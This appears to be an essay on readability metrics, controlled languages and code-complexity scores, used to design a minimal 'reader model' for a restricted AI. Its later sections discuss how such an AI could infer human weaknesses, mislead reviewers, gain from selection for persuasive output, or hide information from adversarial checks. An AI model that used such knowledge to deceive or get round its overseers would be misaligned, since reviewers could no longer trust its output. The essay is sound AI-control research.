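Many US states require insurance policies to reach a minimum readability score. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners' chart *Readability Requirements* (2025) lists a Colorado rule that health policies must score at least 50 on the Flesch test and be no harder than a tenth-grade level. The rule exempts cancellation notices and notices of reduced coverage, which customers arguably need to understand most. Florida's *Readable language in insurance policies* sets the minimum at 45, and West Virginia's *Minimum policy language simplification standards* sets it at 40. Both states also accept comparable tests and have rules about layout.

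These limits are fairly loose. If a policy averages 1.6 syllables per word, its sentences can average about 21 words in Colorado, 26 in Florida and 31 in West Virginia. The limits also apply to averages, so short sentences can offset a long one. A policy with one 100-word exclusion clause and nine 12-word sentences averages 20.8 words per sentence, so it could pass in all three states even if nobody can follow the exclusion. A memory limit that applies to every line would not allow this.

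Florida deems a policy readable if it meets the standards, so an insurer does not have to show that any customer understood it. There is little evidence that such laws have helped policyholders. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC Takes on Readability of Insurance Policies* reports that more than half of the states have long had readability standards, but that some regulators and consumer advocates consider those standards well above most consumers' level. Maryland's acting insurance commissioner said that even her staff had trouble with the water-damage provisions in home insurance.

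### Rewriting texts to improve their scores

The US armed forces also adopted readability formulas, because the Navy alone was adding or revising about 400,000 pages of technical manuals a year and could not test them all on sailors. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, tested whether rewriting a text to score better on these formulas helps readers understand it. They made three new versions of each of eight passages from a standard reading test. One replaced unusual words with words from lists of common ones, another used only simple sentences, and the third did both. Together, the changes halved the average sentence length and lowered the grade level from about 11 to 5.5.

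Navy recruits then read the passages in four experiments. In the first, 230 recruits saw the questions before reading, as someone looking up a fact in a manual would. Easier words raised scores from 60% to 63%, but shorter sentences did not help. Weaker readers did slightly worse with both changes than with the original text. In the second experiment, with 571 recruits, time pressure made little difference. In the third, recruits filled in missing words, and the fully simplified version improved their scores by only 1.5 percentage points.

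The exception was the fourth experiment, in which 244 recruits did not know the questions in advance and had to answer from memory. Easier words improved the weaker readers' scores by 13%, but this change had affected the grade level least, so the formula did not rank the versions correctly.

When Duffy and U'Ren looked at the eight passages separately, they found that recruits did better on original versions with lower grade levels, with correlations of −0.70 in the first experiment and −0.57 in the fourth. So the formula predicted which passages were easier, and the test questions were sensitive enough to detect the difference. But when the researchers lowered a passage's grade level, comprehension mostly stayed the same.

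Other rewriting experiments have had similar results. Anderson and Davison describe a study by Charrow and Charrow (1979) of the instructions that judges give to juries. Versions with shorter sentences and simpler words did not improve recall and sometimes made it worse. A second set of revisions focused on the important information and matched the structure of each sentence to its content. These versions significantly improved recall, although their readability scores hardly differed from those of the originals. One sentence about negligence had 17 words both before and after revision.

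Revising a text can improve comprehension while making its readability score worse. Beck and colleagues (1984) revised two children's stories by replacing unclear pronouns and explaining how events were related. Both skilled and less skilled third-graders remembered the central events of the revised stories better, even though those versions scored one grade harder.

### Why the correlation breaks

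A score can predict comprehension without affecting it if both depend on something else. Suppose half of all writers are careful, and readers answer 70% of questions correctly about their texts, compared with 50% for texts by careless writers. Careful writers use short sentences in 80% of their texts and careless writers in 20%, but sentence length itself makes no difference to readers. Readers will then average 66% on texts with short sentences (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50) and 54% on the others. If a regulator sees this 12-point gap and requires short sentences, the overall average will stay at 60% even if every writer complies.

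Anderson and Davison propose a similar explanation for difficult words. A text with many unfamiliar words is usually about an unfamiliar topic, and they believe not knowing the topic causes most of the difficulty. Easier words don't supply that knowledge. In four studies they describe, replacing between a sixth and a third of the content words with harder synonyms explained only about 4% of the differences in comprehension.

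They also argue that the original correlations were less impressive than they looked, because researchers had averaged results over whole school grades and compared texts ranging from first-grade books to advanced ones. In one such study, features of the text explained 80–85% of the variation in results. When other researchers repeated it with seventh-graders and texts suitable for them, the figure fell to 20–40%. A developer choosing between two drafts of the same proof would be comparing an even narrower range of texts.

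Optimizing text for a readability formula can also make it harder to understand. Deleting "because" or "if" is often the easiest way to shorten a sentence, but in experiments cited by Anderson and Davison, such words helped readers whenever two clauses could be related in more than one way. In a 1982 study with Robert Kantor, Davison found that people adapting texts for schools did best when they worked as conscientious writers rather than trying to fit a formula. An AI that searches through thousands of drafts for the best score would probably find many more ways to raise the score without helping readers.

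The parameters of a thin reader model have somewhat better support because researchers have varied some of them directly. In the experiments on rules about aliens, for instance, adding new concepts slowed people down. But those experiments varied one feature at a time, so they do not show how a system would change the rest of the text to stay within a limit.

### Recent tests with readers

Newer studies have compared readability scores with eye movements. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, used data from 638 adults who read newspaper articles either in their original form or as simplified by language teachers. People read the simplified versions a little faster, by about 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 32 for others. The researchers then checked whether texts whose scores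 improved more also showed larger gains in reading ease.

Most of the 20 scoring methods tested predicted reading ease poorly. The 20 included six traditional formulas, two commercial systems used in education, and ratings by large language models. The newer methods were no better than the old ones. Simple properties such as word length and frequency did as well as these methods or better, and surprisal, which measures how unpredictable a word is, tended to do best. Measures of memory load mostly had no significant correlation with reading ease, which fits the weak results for Gibson's count of pending words.

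People can find a text easy to read without understanding it, so studies that test comprehension are more informative. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, compared summaries of medical research written by people with summaries written by a language model. The model's summaries had better readability scores, and readers rated the two kinds about equally, but they answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human ones. Readers gave the lowest simplicity ratings to the summaries the model wrote when told to prioritise simplicity. The participants were online workers, and only about a third of their complete responses passed the researchers' strictest quality checks, so the size of the difference in comprehension is uncertain.

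AI can make texts easier to understand, however. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), 4,563 people read either original texts or versions simplified by Google's Gemini. Correct answers rose from 44.3% to 48.2% overall, and by 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles. The researchers had optimised the instructions to Gemini over 824 rounds, using one language model to judge readability and another to penalise lost or distorted information. They did not optimise against a formula, because changes in Flesch–Kincaid scores corresponded poorly to people's judgements. So optimisation worked here with judges that had rich models of human readers, and with a separate check on content.

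Smaller studies of medical documents have mixed results. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, reports simplified by ChatGPT scored better on the Flesch test and led to more correct answers. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a review of research on clinic letters, describes a study in which four of five readability scores did not change significantly, but 15 patient representatives rated their understanding of the diagnosis at 4.4 out of 5 with the simplified letters, compared with 2.6 with the originals. The study did not test their understanding, but the ratings suggest that formulas can miss real improvements as well as indicate false ones.

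Many researchers still rely on readability formulas alone. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of AI-simplified material for patients. Readability scores generally improved, but the simplified texts were often less accurate, and none of the studies tested whether laypeople understood them.

Tailoring a text to its reader may help more than any general setting, although a restricted AI would lack the information to do it. In *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people read expert-written summaries of medical research, and then other summaries that an AI had adapted to questions they had just asked. Participants understood the adapted summaries better, but they all read the expert summaries first, and asking questions may have helped by itself. Some methods of personalisation also increased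 the risk of invented facts and of reinforcing readers' biases.

### A restricted vocabulary for aircraft manuals

Controlled languages limit which words and grammar an author may use. The best-known example is Simplified Technical English, which the European aerospace industry developed in the 1980s for maintenance manuals. Many mechanics who read these manuals are not native English speakers. Its dictionary has roughly 900 approved words, and companies may add technical names for their own parts and processes. An instruction may have at most 20 words and a descriptive sentence at most 25. Authors must usually write one instruction per sentence and may not string more than three nouns together.

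This restricted vocabulary is a concept library with some step limits, but it also controls meaning. Each approved word generally has one meaning and one part of speech. "Follow" means "come after", so writers tell mechanics to "obey" instructions. "Close" is a verb, so writers can tell a mechanic to close a door but must use "near" to describe standing beside it. These rules remove ambiguities that readability formulas cannot detect.

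Controlled languages have better evidence from readers than formulas do, though there is little of it. Shubert, Spyridakis and colleagues (1995), in *The Comprehensibility of Simplified English in Procedures*, tested 121 people on two procedures. Simplified English significantly improved comprehension of the more complex procedure and made information in it easier to find. Chervak, Drury and Ouellette (1996) tested 175 aircraft mechanics on real work instructions and also found fewer comprehension errors with Simplified English, especially for difficult instructions and among non-native speakers.

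This seems to conflict with the Navy experiments, which also used common words and short sentences. One likely reason for the difference is that Duffy and U'Ren replaced words in general reading passages, whereas Simplified Technical English requires authors to use the same word for the same thing throughout a procedure. The mechanics also already knew the equipment, so wording probably accounted for more of what could confuse them. The Simplified Technical English studies tested all the rules together, so they can't show whether the 20-word sentence limit helps.

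A restricted AI could learn these rules without learning much about people, because the dictionary and the grammar are short and explicit. Checking whether a text follows the rules is harder. A program can easily count words and look them up, but it must understand a sentence to check that each word is used in its approved sense. The language also has no rule against leaving out a necessary step.

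### Complexity scores for code

Programmers have to read one another's code, and many companies use automatic checks to reject code that seems too complex. The oldest common measure is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. For a single function, it is the number of decision points plus one, and McCabe suggested a limit of 10. A newer measure from the company SonarSource, cognitive complexity, is meant to reflect how hard code is for people to follow. It adds one point for each interruption in the flow of the code, plus another for each level of nesting.

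| Code | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Three conditions, one after another | 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Three conditions, each inside the previous one | 4 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| A choice between ten listed cases | 11 | 1 |

Cognitive complexity, the newer measure, seems more sensible because a reader deep inside nested conditions has to remember all of them, while someone reading a list of cases can look at one at a time. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) tested it with data from earlier experiments, which contained about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code. People took longer to understand code with higher cognitive complexity and rated it as harder. The results for accuracy were less clear, as they were with the rules about aliens.

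In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino and colleagues compared 121 measures, including some of documentation and of the programmers' experience, with 444 evaluations by 63 developers. No single measure captured how well the developers understood the code. Combinations of measures did somewhat better but were still not accurate enough for practical use. One reason may be that a short function with no conditions can still be hard to understand if it depends on an unfamiliar library or has misleading names.

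These measures are also easy to game. A function with 12 decisions has a cyclomatic complexity of 13 and fails a limit of 10. If the programmer moves six decisions to a second function, each function has a complexity of about 7 and passes. This can improve the code if the second function does one clear job and has a good name. Otherwise, the reader faces the same 12 decisions and also has to jump between two places.

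### Where a few constants did predict behaviour

The best case for a thin model comes from research on computer users. In the early 1980s, Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell proposed that designers could predict how long a task would take by adding up the times of its basic actions. In their keystroke-level model, a keystroke takes a skilled typist about 0.2 seconds, pointing with a mouse takes 1.1 seconds, moving a hand between mouse and keyboard takes 0.4 seconds, and mentally preparing for the next part of the task takes 1.35 seconds.

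Suppose a user clicks on a box, types a five-letter word and presses Enter. They prepare, move a hand to the mouse, point, click, move the hand back and press six keys. If a click takes as long as a keystroke, the prediction is

1.35 + 0.4 + 1.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 6 × 0.2 = 4.65 seconds

Card, Moran and Newell tested the model on 28 users, 10 computer systems and 14 tasks, and its typical error was about 21%. That is accurate enough to choose between two designs when one is clearly faster. A later model in the same family predicted that a new workstation for telephone operators would be slower than the old one, although the company expected it to save time, and a field trial by Gray, John and Atwood (1993) confirmed the prediction.

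*The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction* (Card, Moran and Newell, 1983) describes the user as a set of simple processors, each with a few constants. One constant is a working memory of about three chunks, or about seven with help from long-term memory. So a successful engineering model has already included the memory limit that a simple reader model would use, although the book's keystroke predictions did not depend on that limit.

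The tasks suited the model for several reasons. The users were experienced and made no errors, and the designer knew in advance which method they would use. The actions happened mostly one after another, so their times could simply be added. The outcome was time, which is easy to measure. Card, Moran and Newell did not claim to predict how long people need to learn a system, how they decide what to do or which mistakes they make. (Even in routine tasks, the designer needs rules for where to put the mental pauses, which nobody can observe directly.)

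The model also remains useful when designers optimise for it. Removing a keystroke from a task saves the user about 0.2 seconds, because the user had to press that key. By contrast, an editor who removes "because" from a maintenance report shortens the sentence, but the reader still has to work out why the operator closed the valve.

Some parts of a reviewer's work are similarly routine. An engineer who compares 200 measurements with a table of permitted values uses the same known method for each, so a few constants could probably predict how long the work takes. Blum and Vempala's estimate of one second per step was about right for people who had memorised their password key. But an engineer who asks what the table has left out has no fixed method, so there is no list of actions whose times could be added up.

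## What the parameters would tell a restricted AI about people

The keystroke-level model needs only a few constants about typists, and someone who had only those constants would learn very little about people. Developers of a restricted AI would want it to learn just as little from a thin reader model. Two of that model's three parameters are single numbers, but the third is a list, which can contain much more information.

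### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the memory limit can be any whole number from 1 to 16, four such questions are enough to identify it, because 2⁴ = 16. A step length with the same range takes another four bits. Together, the two numbers take eight bits, the same as one character in a plain text file.

For the concept library, suppose developers choose 3,000 words that readers know, about as many as on the Dale–Chall list, from a dictionary of 100,000. The number of possible lists is

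100,000! / (3,000! × 97,000!)

and the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of this. A simpler calculation gives almost the same result. For each word in the dictionary, the list answers whether readers know it, and 3% of the answers are "yes". On average, an answer with those odds carries

−0.03 log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 log₂ 0.97 ≈ 0.152 + 0.043 ≈ 0.194 bits

so 100,000 answers carry about 19,400 bits. That is over 2,400 times as much as the other two parameters together.

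This assumes that the AI already has the dictionary. Otherwise, it also has to learn the words. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) gives rough estimates of how much an English speaker learns about the language. It allows 10 bits for each word's form and 300 for its meaning. The 300 comes from treating meanings as regions in a 300-dimensional space and assuming that learning a word provides about one bit per dimension. There is no agreed theory of meaning, and the paper's lower and upper bounds for meaning are about 14 and 1,000 bits per word.

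| Information | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| Memory limit from 1 to 16 | 4 |
| Step length from 1 to 16 | 4 |
| Which 3,000 of 100,000 words readers know | 19,400 |
| Forms and meanings of those 3,000 words | 930,000 |
| Everything an adult has learned about how English works | 12,500,000 |

Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is that syntax contains only about 700 bits of information, so developers could probably add a limit on nested clauses without revealing much more to the system.

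In a mathematical library, the definitions are information about mathematics, which a restricted AI may already have. Only the choice of concepts is information about people. Choosing 3,000 of the roughly 460,000 elements in Mathlib takes about 26,000 bits. Developers could save nearly all of these bits by replacing the list with a rule, such as "readers know everything up to a certain depth". Mathlib has about 300 levels, so specifying a depth takes only nine bits. But readers know some subjects much more deeply than others, so a system using a single depth would explain some things they know and skip some things they don't.

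Most of the human model is therefore in the library, and developers can't shrink the library much without making it fit its readers less well. Preparing several libraries for different readers would add more information, because comparing them would show which concepts people tend to learn late.

### What a library shows about its authors

The number of bits in a description limits how many possibilities it can rule out, but doesn't measure how useful it is for predicting or misleading people. For example, 33 bits are enough to identify one person among eight billion. An everyday vocabulary that includes "afraid", "promise" and "boss", with their meanings, could teach a system that people feel fear, make commitments and take orders. The choice of a mathematical library takes slightly more bits but would be far less useful to a manipulator.

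Even so, Aksenov and colleagues point out that Mathlib covers mathematics unevenly and that its contributors' choices partly shape its structure. They also suggest using it to measure which mathematics people find interesting. One of their measures gives a high score to a result with a short statement and a very long proof. Another is based on how much the available definitions shorten a result. They would refine these scores with a method like PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the number and importance of the pages that link to them. A lemma would score higher if many important results depended on it.

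They aim to steer AI systems towards mathematics that people will appreciate. A restricted AI with access to Mathlib could do the same calculation to estimate what its readers value. It might also guess that people avoid long entries, since the typical length hardly changes with depth, although a library could have this property for other reasons. It may be able to infer what contributors found difficult from where they divided an argument into many small lemmas. So withholding the memory limit from a system that has all of Mathlib would achieve little.

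Developers could remove some of this information by supplying the list of known concepts without the proofs and comments, and by replacing each name with an arbitrary code that a separate program translates back for readers. The system would then learn nothing about English from the library. It would still learn which concepts people use, because it needs to know this to write for them.

### How much a strong reasoner could infer

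A very capable system might learn much more from a short description than its developers intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, illustrated this in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). Stars start to change in brightness, one per second, and each change represents one bit. Humanity, whose average IQ in the story is 140, receives about 4.2 million bits in a month and a half. After years of analysis, one of the two leading theories is that the bits form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years after the first and supports this theory, and physicists start to work out how the objects move.

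Much later, the senders try to teach people the word "rock". People conclude that the senders are not very bright, work out how they might have evolved, and carefully persuade them to give access to their computer network. The senders live far more slowly than people, so only three days pass for them between their first attempt to speak and their defeat.

Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can infer from it, but argues that the limit is much higher than people assume. On average, one bit can at most halve the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits can reduce a million possibilities to one. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

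The story is fiction, so it can't show that any real system could do this. The choice of 3,000 words also contains less than 1% as many bits as the first picture. But the people in the story learn about the senders' minds partly from how simply the senders explain things, and a memory limit of four would be a similar clue.

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in detail to the claim about the apple, objecting mainly that too many theories fit a few frames of video. The apple may appear to fall because masses attract each other, because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, or because the ground exerts a constant force on everything. A video of two falling apples would even seem to count against Newton's theory, because the attraction between them is billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze and doesn't visibly move them towards each other.

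More video of the same kind would hardly help, since the 2,001st frame adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. To measure the attraction between ordinary objects, Henry Cavendish had to build equipment that excluded wind and vibration. At the end of the post, titotal reveals that the example pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics from software that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor general relativity.

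A memory limit of four also has many possible explanations. The readers could have small memories or small screens, they could be programs with only four storage locations, or somebody could be setting a puzzle. A system might generate the right explanation but have no way to confirm it. It might act on a guess, but a guess about readers' psychology based on one number would often be wrong.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Yudkowsky's theoretical ideal, Solomonoff induction, requires considering every program that could have produced the data and giving more weight to simpler ones, which no real computer can do. Even testing every 100-bit program (about 13 characters of text) would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion programs per second. But good reasoners don't search this blindly, so the calculation shows only that the ideal is a poor guide to what an actual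 system could do.

People can decode structured data quickly. In a 2022 online contest based on the same idea, the organiser posted a file of numbers and gave participants two weeks to find the short program behind it, but they found it in two days. The organiser then judged the task too easy, because the file used a standard number format and contained everything the program had produced. The participants were also looking for a mathematical rule, whereas human psychology is the product of a long and partly accidental history. A list of mathematical terms contains very little of that history.

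Neither side's argument settles what a restricted AI would infer, and titotal concedes that a real system would have far more data than two or three frames. It could also learn from its tasks, its code and perhaps its hardware. But, as noted in the reply, a fixed description gives a system no opportunity to experiment. A system that receives responses to its output can change one feature at a time and see how the responses change. How much it could learn about its readers therefore depends on where developers apply the limits and what information they send back.

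### Three places for the limits

Developers could build the limits into the AI's objective, so that it searches for correct output within them. This gives the AI the most information, because it needs either the parameters themselves or enough rewards and penalties to reconstruct them. A memory limit is easy to reconstruct, since the AI can halve the range of possible limits with each test and identify any limit from 1 to 16 items in four tests.

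This placement lets the AI look for a readable argument from the start, but the AI will also look for loopholes, as programmers do when they split a function in two to pass a complexity check. Requiring readability may also make the AI less accurate. The prover that Kirchner and colleagues trained to be both correct and checkable solved about 60% of the grade-school problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct.

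A second possibility is to leave the AI unchanged and have a separate program rewrite its output. Kim and Lee (2026) tested a version of this with language models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems. Then they froze it and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller model could check them. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator's versions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained to do both jobs was right only 22.3% of the time.

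Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single model had no separate space to reason before it wrote its solution, which may explain part of that gap. They also did not test human readers, though they observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

In this arrangement, the solver learns nothing from the readability requirement, because its training ends before the translator's begins. The translator does learn a good deal, and Kim and Lee's even practised writing convincing solutions with wrong answers, which the checker needed as training examples. Developers of a restricted AI would want a much simpler rewriter that they could inspect in full. This seems feasible for formal proofs, at least for changes in step size, since Schiller and Benzmüller's program already merges single inferences into larger steps.

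A rewriter also has to preserve the meaning. Kim and Lee counted a translation as faithful if its final answer matched the solver's, which was true of 99.8% of them on the test set. Matching answers is a reasonable test for a sum but much too weak for a bridge, because two designs can have the same calculated cost and strength but differ in a critical joint. For formal proofs, Lean can confirm that the original and the rewrite prove the same statement. A proof that can't be expressed briefly in familiar concepts is harder, because the rewriter would have to find a new argument, and a program capable of that might itself need to be a restricted AI.

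The third option is a filter that discards any output outside the limits. The AI needs no parameters, but it will rarely write anything acceptable by chance. If each line of a proof has a 95% chance of meeting the limits, independently of the others, a 100-line proof will pass about 0.6% of the time. Developers would need about 170 attempts on average to get one that passes, and many more if the AI's usual style is further from what people can read. The AI learns nothing unless someone uses the results to adjust it, but developers would be strongly tempted to do that after discarding so many proofs.

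### How feedback accumulates

An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit, and less if the outcome is predictable. When a filter accepts 90% of outputs, the average verdict carries about 0.47 bits. So 10,000 verdicts could convey up to 4,700 bits, which is far more than it takes to convey the memory limit and about a quarter of the information in a 3,000-word library.

If a fixed program gives the verdicts, though, they depend only on the output and the program's settings, so even a billion verdicts can't reveal more about people than the settings contain. Verdicts from human reviewers don't have that limit. A million of them could convey up to a million bits, including information nobody would put in a written specification, such as which mistakes people overlook.

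*Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that some training methods designed for human feedback might also work with feedback from an independent algorithm. A fixed readability checker would be one such algorithm. It could provide all the feedback needed for routine training, and developers could reserve human reviewers for a final audit.

Written comments and judgements about reasoning convey more about people than a simple verdict does. In the 2021 debate with Garrabrant, Shah estimated that rewarding a physics system for its reasoning as well as its results would increase its information about humans roughly tenfold, but admitted making the number up. Shah thought the increase might be only 1% for a sales or marketing system, which has to model people anyway.

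Selection can favour persuasive output even if the AI receives no feedback. Suppose engineers build 50 versions of a system and keep the one whose designs reviewers like best. Their choice conveys at most log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits, and none of the versions receives any information about the reviewers. But if each version has a 1 in 50 chance of presenting its designs in a way that hides their faults, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%, and the reviewers may well prefer such a version.

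The bit count alone may be a poor guide to risk, because five or six bits of selection for approval could do more harm than thousands of bits about which theorems people know. Developers could limit the damage by fixing the parameters before they see any output, building fewer versions, and giving the final audit to reviewers who took no part in the selection.

### Hiding information during training

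Information about people could also reach the system by routes other than the parameters. In 2021, Christiano suggested hiding such information so that an AI would answer questions honestly instead of predicting what a person would say. Such a prediction earns the same reward as an honest answer whenever it satisfies the person judging it. But the prediction is harder to make without information about people, so hiding that information might make training more likely to produce honest answers.

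One problem Christiano saw was that some of this information would leak anyway. A concept library would leak it especially directly, because its purpose is to list concepts that people use. Another problem is that an AI could learn to translate between its own picture of the world and a human one, and then report whatever a person would believe. Hiding other facts would not prevent this, because the training questions and answers already contain enough information to learn the translation. Any AI that writes its own explanations for people has to do some of this translation. A separate rewriter would take over much of that work, which is another reason to use one.

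Developers also can't easily confirm that an AI has no information about people. They could train a second network, an adversary, to extract such information from the AI's internal states, and then train the AI until the adversary fails. This works for a secret that the adversary doesn't have, such as a random number. But facts about people are the same in every training run, so the adversary can learn them itself, and developers can't infer from its correct answers that the AI has them too. If developers give the adversary too little time or computing power to learn these facts, the AI may be able to hide information from it.

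The numerical parameters are easier to test because developers can vary them. They could train several copies of the system, each with a rewriter or filter set to a random memory limit between 1 and 16. An adversary that had not seen the settings would then try to identify each copy's limit from its internal states. Random guessing would be right one time in 16, so a much higher success rate would mean that the limit had leaked. The test would be expensive, and it would not detect other facts the system might have learned about people.

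Christiano's unease about depending on a fixed set of hidden facts also applies to the parameters, because developers can't change their readers' memory capacity after a leak the way they could change a password. He said he might return to the idea of hiding information if other approaches failed.

### Limits as knowledge of weakness

A system can learn from a stated limit roughly where readers start to struggle, and a deceptive system could use this. The library raises the same concern, because readers may find it hard to question anything missing from it. This is a real drawback for a proposal meant to make deception harder.

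Developers can reduce how much the parameters reveal about people by setting limits well below the point of failure. If most readers can relate four things at once and the stated limit is three, the system learns that three is acceptable but not where people fail. Developers can also leave some familiar concepts out of the library, so that a missing concept is no longer a reliable sign that people don't know it. Both measures make explanations longer.

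A separate checker would also stop output that exceeds the limits from reaching reviewers, whatever the system has inferred. The parameters don't describe most of the remaining weaknesses. In the experiments with robot rules, for instance, people tended to approve specifications that allowed the robot to lose, and the size of the specification made no significant difference. A faulty system could benefit from that tendency without any information about memory, so keeping the memory limit secret would offer little protection.

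A rich model of humans contains far more than a few cognitive limits. A system trained on large amounts of human text can draw on psychology papers about the limits of memory, and also on many examples of advertising, fraud and successful excuses. By comparison, choosing 3,000 concepts from Mathlib takes about 0.2% of the bits that Mollica and Piantadosi estimate for everything an adult knows about English, and their estimate leaves out most knowledge about people. The kind of information matters more than the amount, and the mathematical library is much safer in that respect too.

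Kumar and Garrabrant might still object to a thin reader model because it is a compromise. They argue that developers should model people very well if doing so is a good idea, and otherwise avoid it altogether. A thin model could help a system produce output that reviewers find agreeable without helping it understand what they want.

Their own reasoning partly answers this, because the danger they describe depends on how much the system's information reveals about how people judge its work. A memory limit mainly reveals what makes the output easy for them to read. An audit would lose little of its independence if reviewers judged correctness separately from ease of reading, and rather more if they took clear writing as a sign of a sound design.

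This seems a good trade for a system that is only somewhat more capable than people and has no other source of information about them. Eight bits and a list of mathematical concepts would give it little help in deceiving anyone, provided that reviewers' reactions don't feed back into training. The size of the description will hardly matter if the system can learn about people on its own, as Shah expects a vastly smarter system with its own goals to do.
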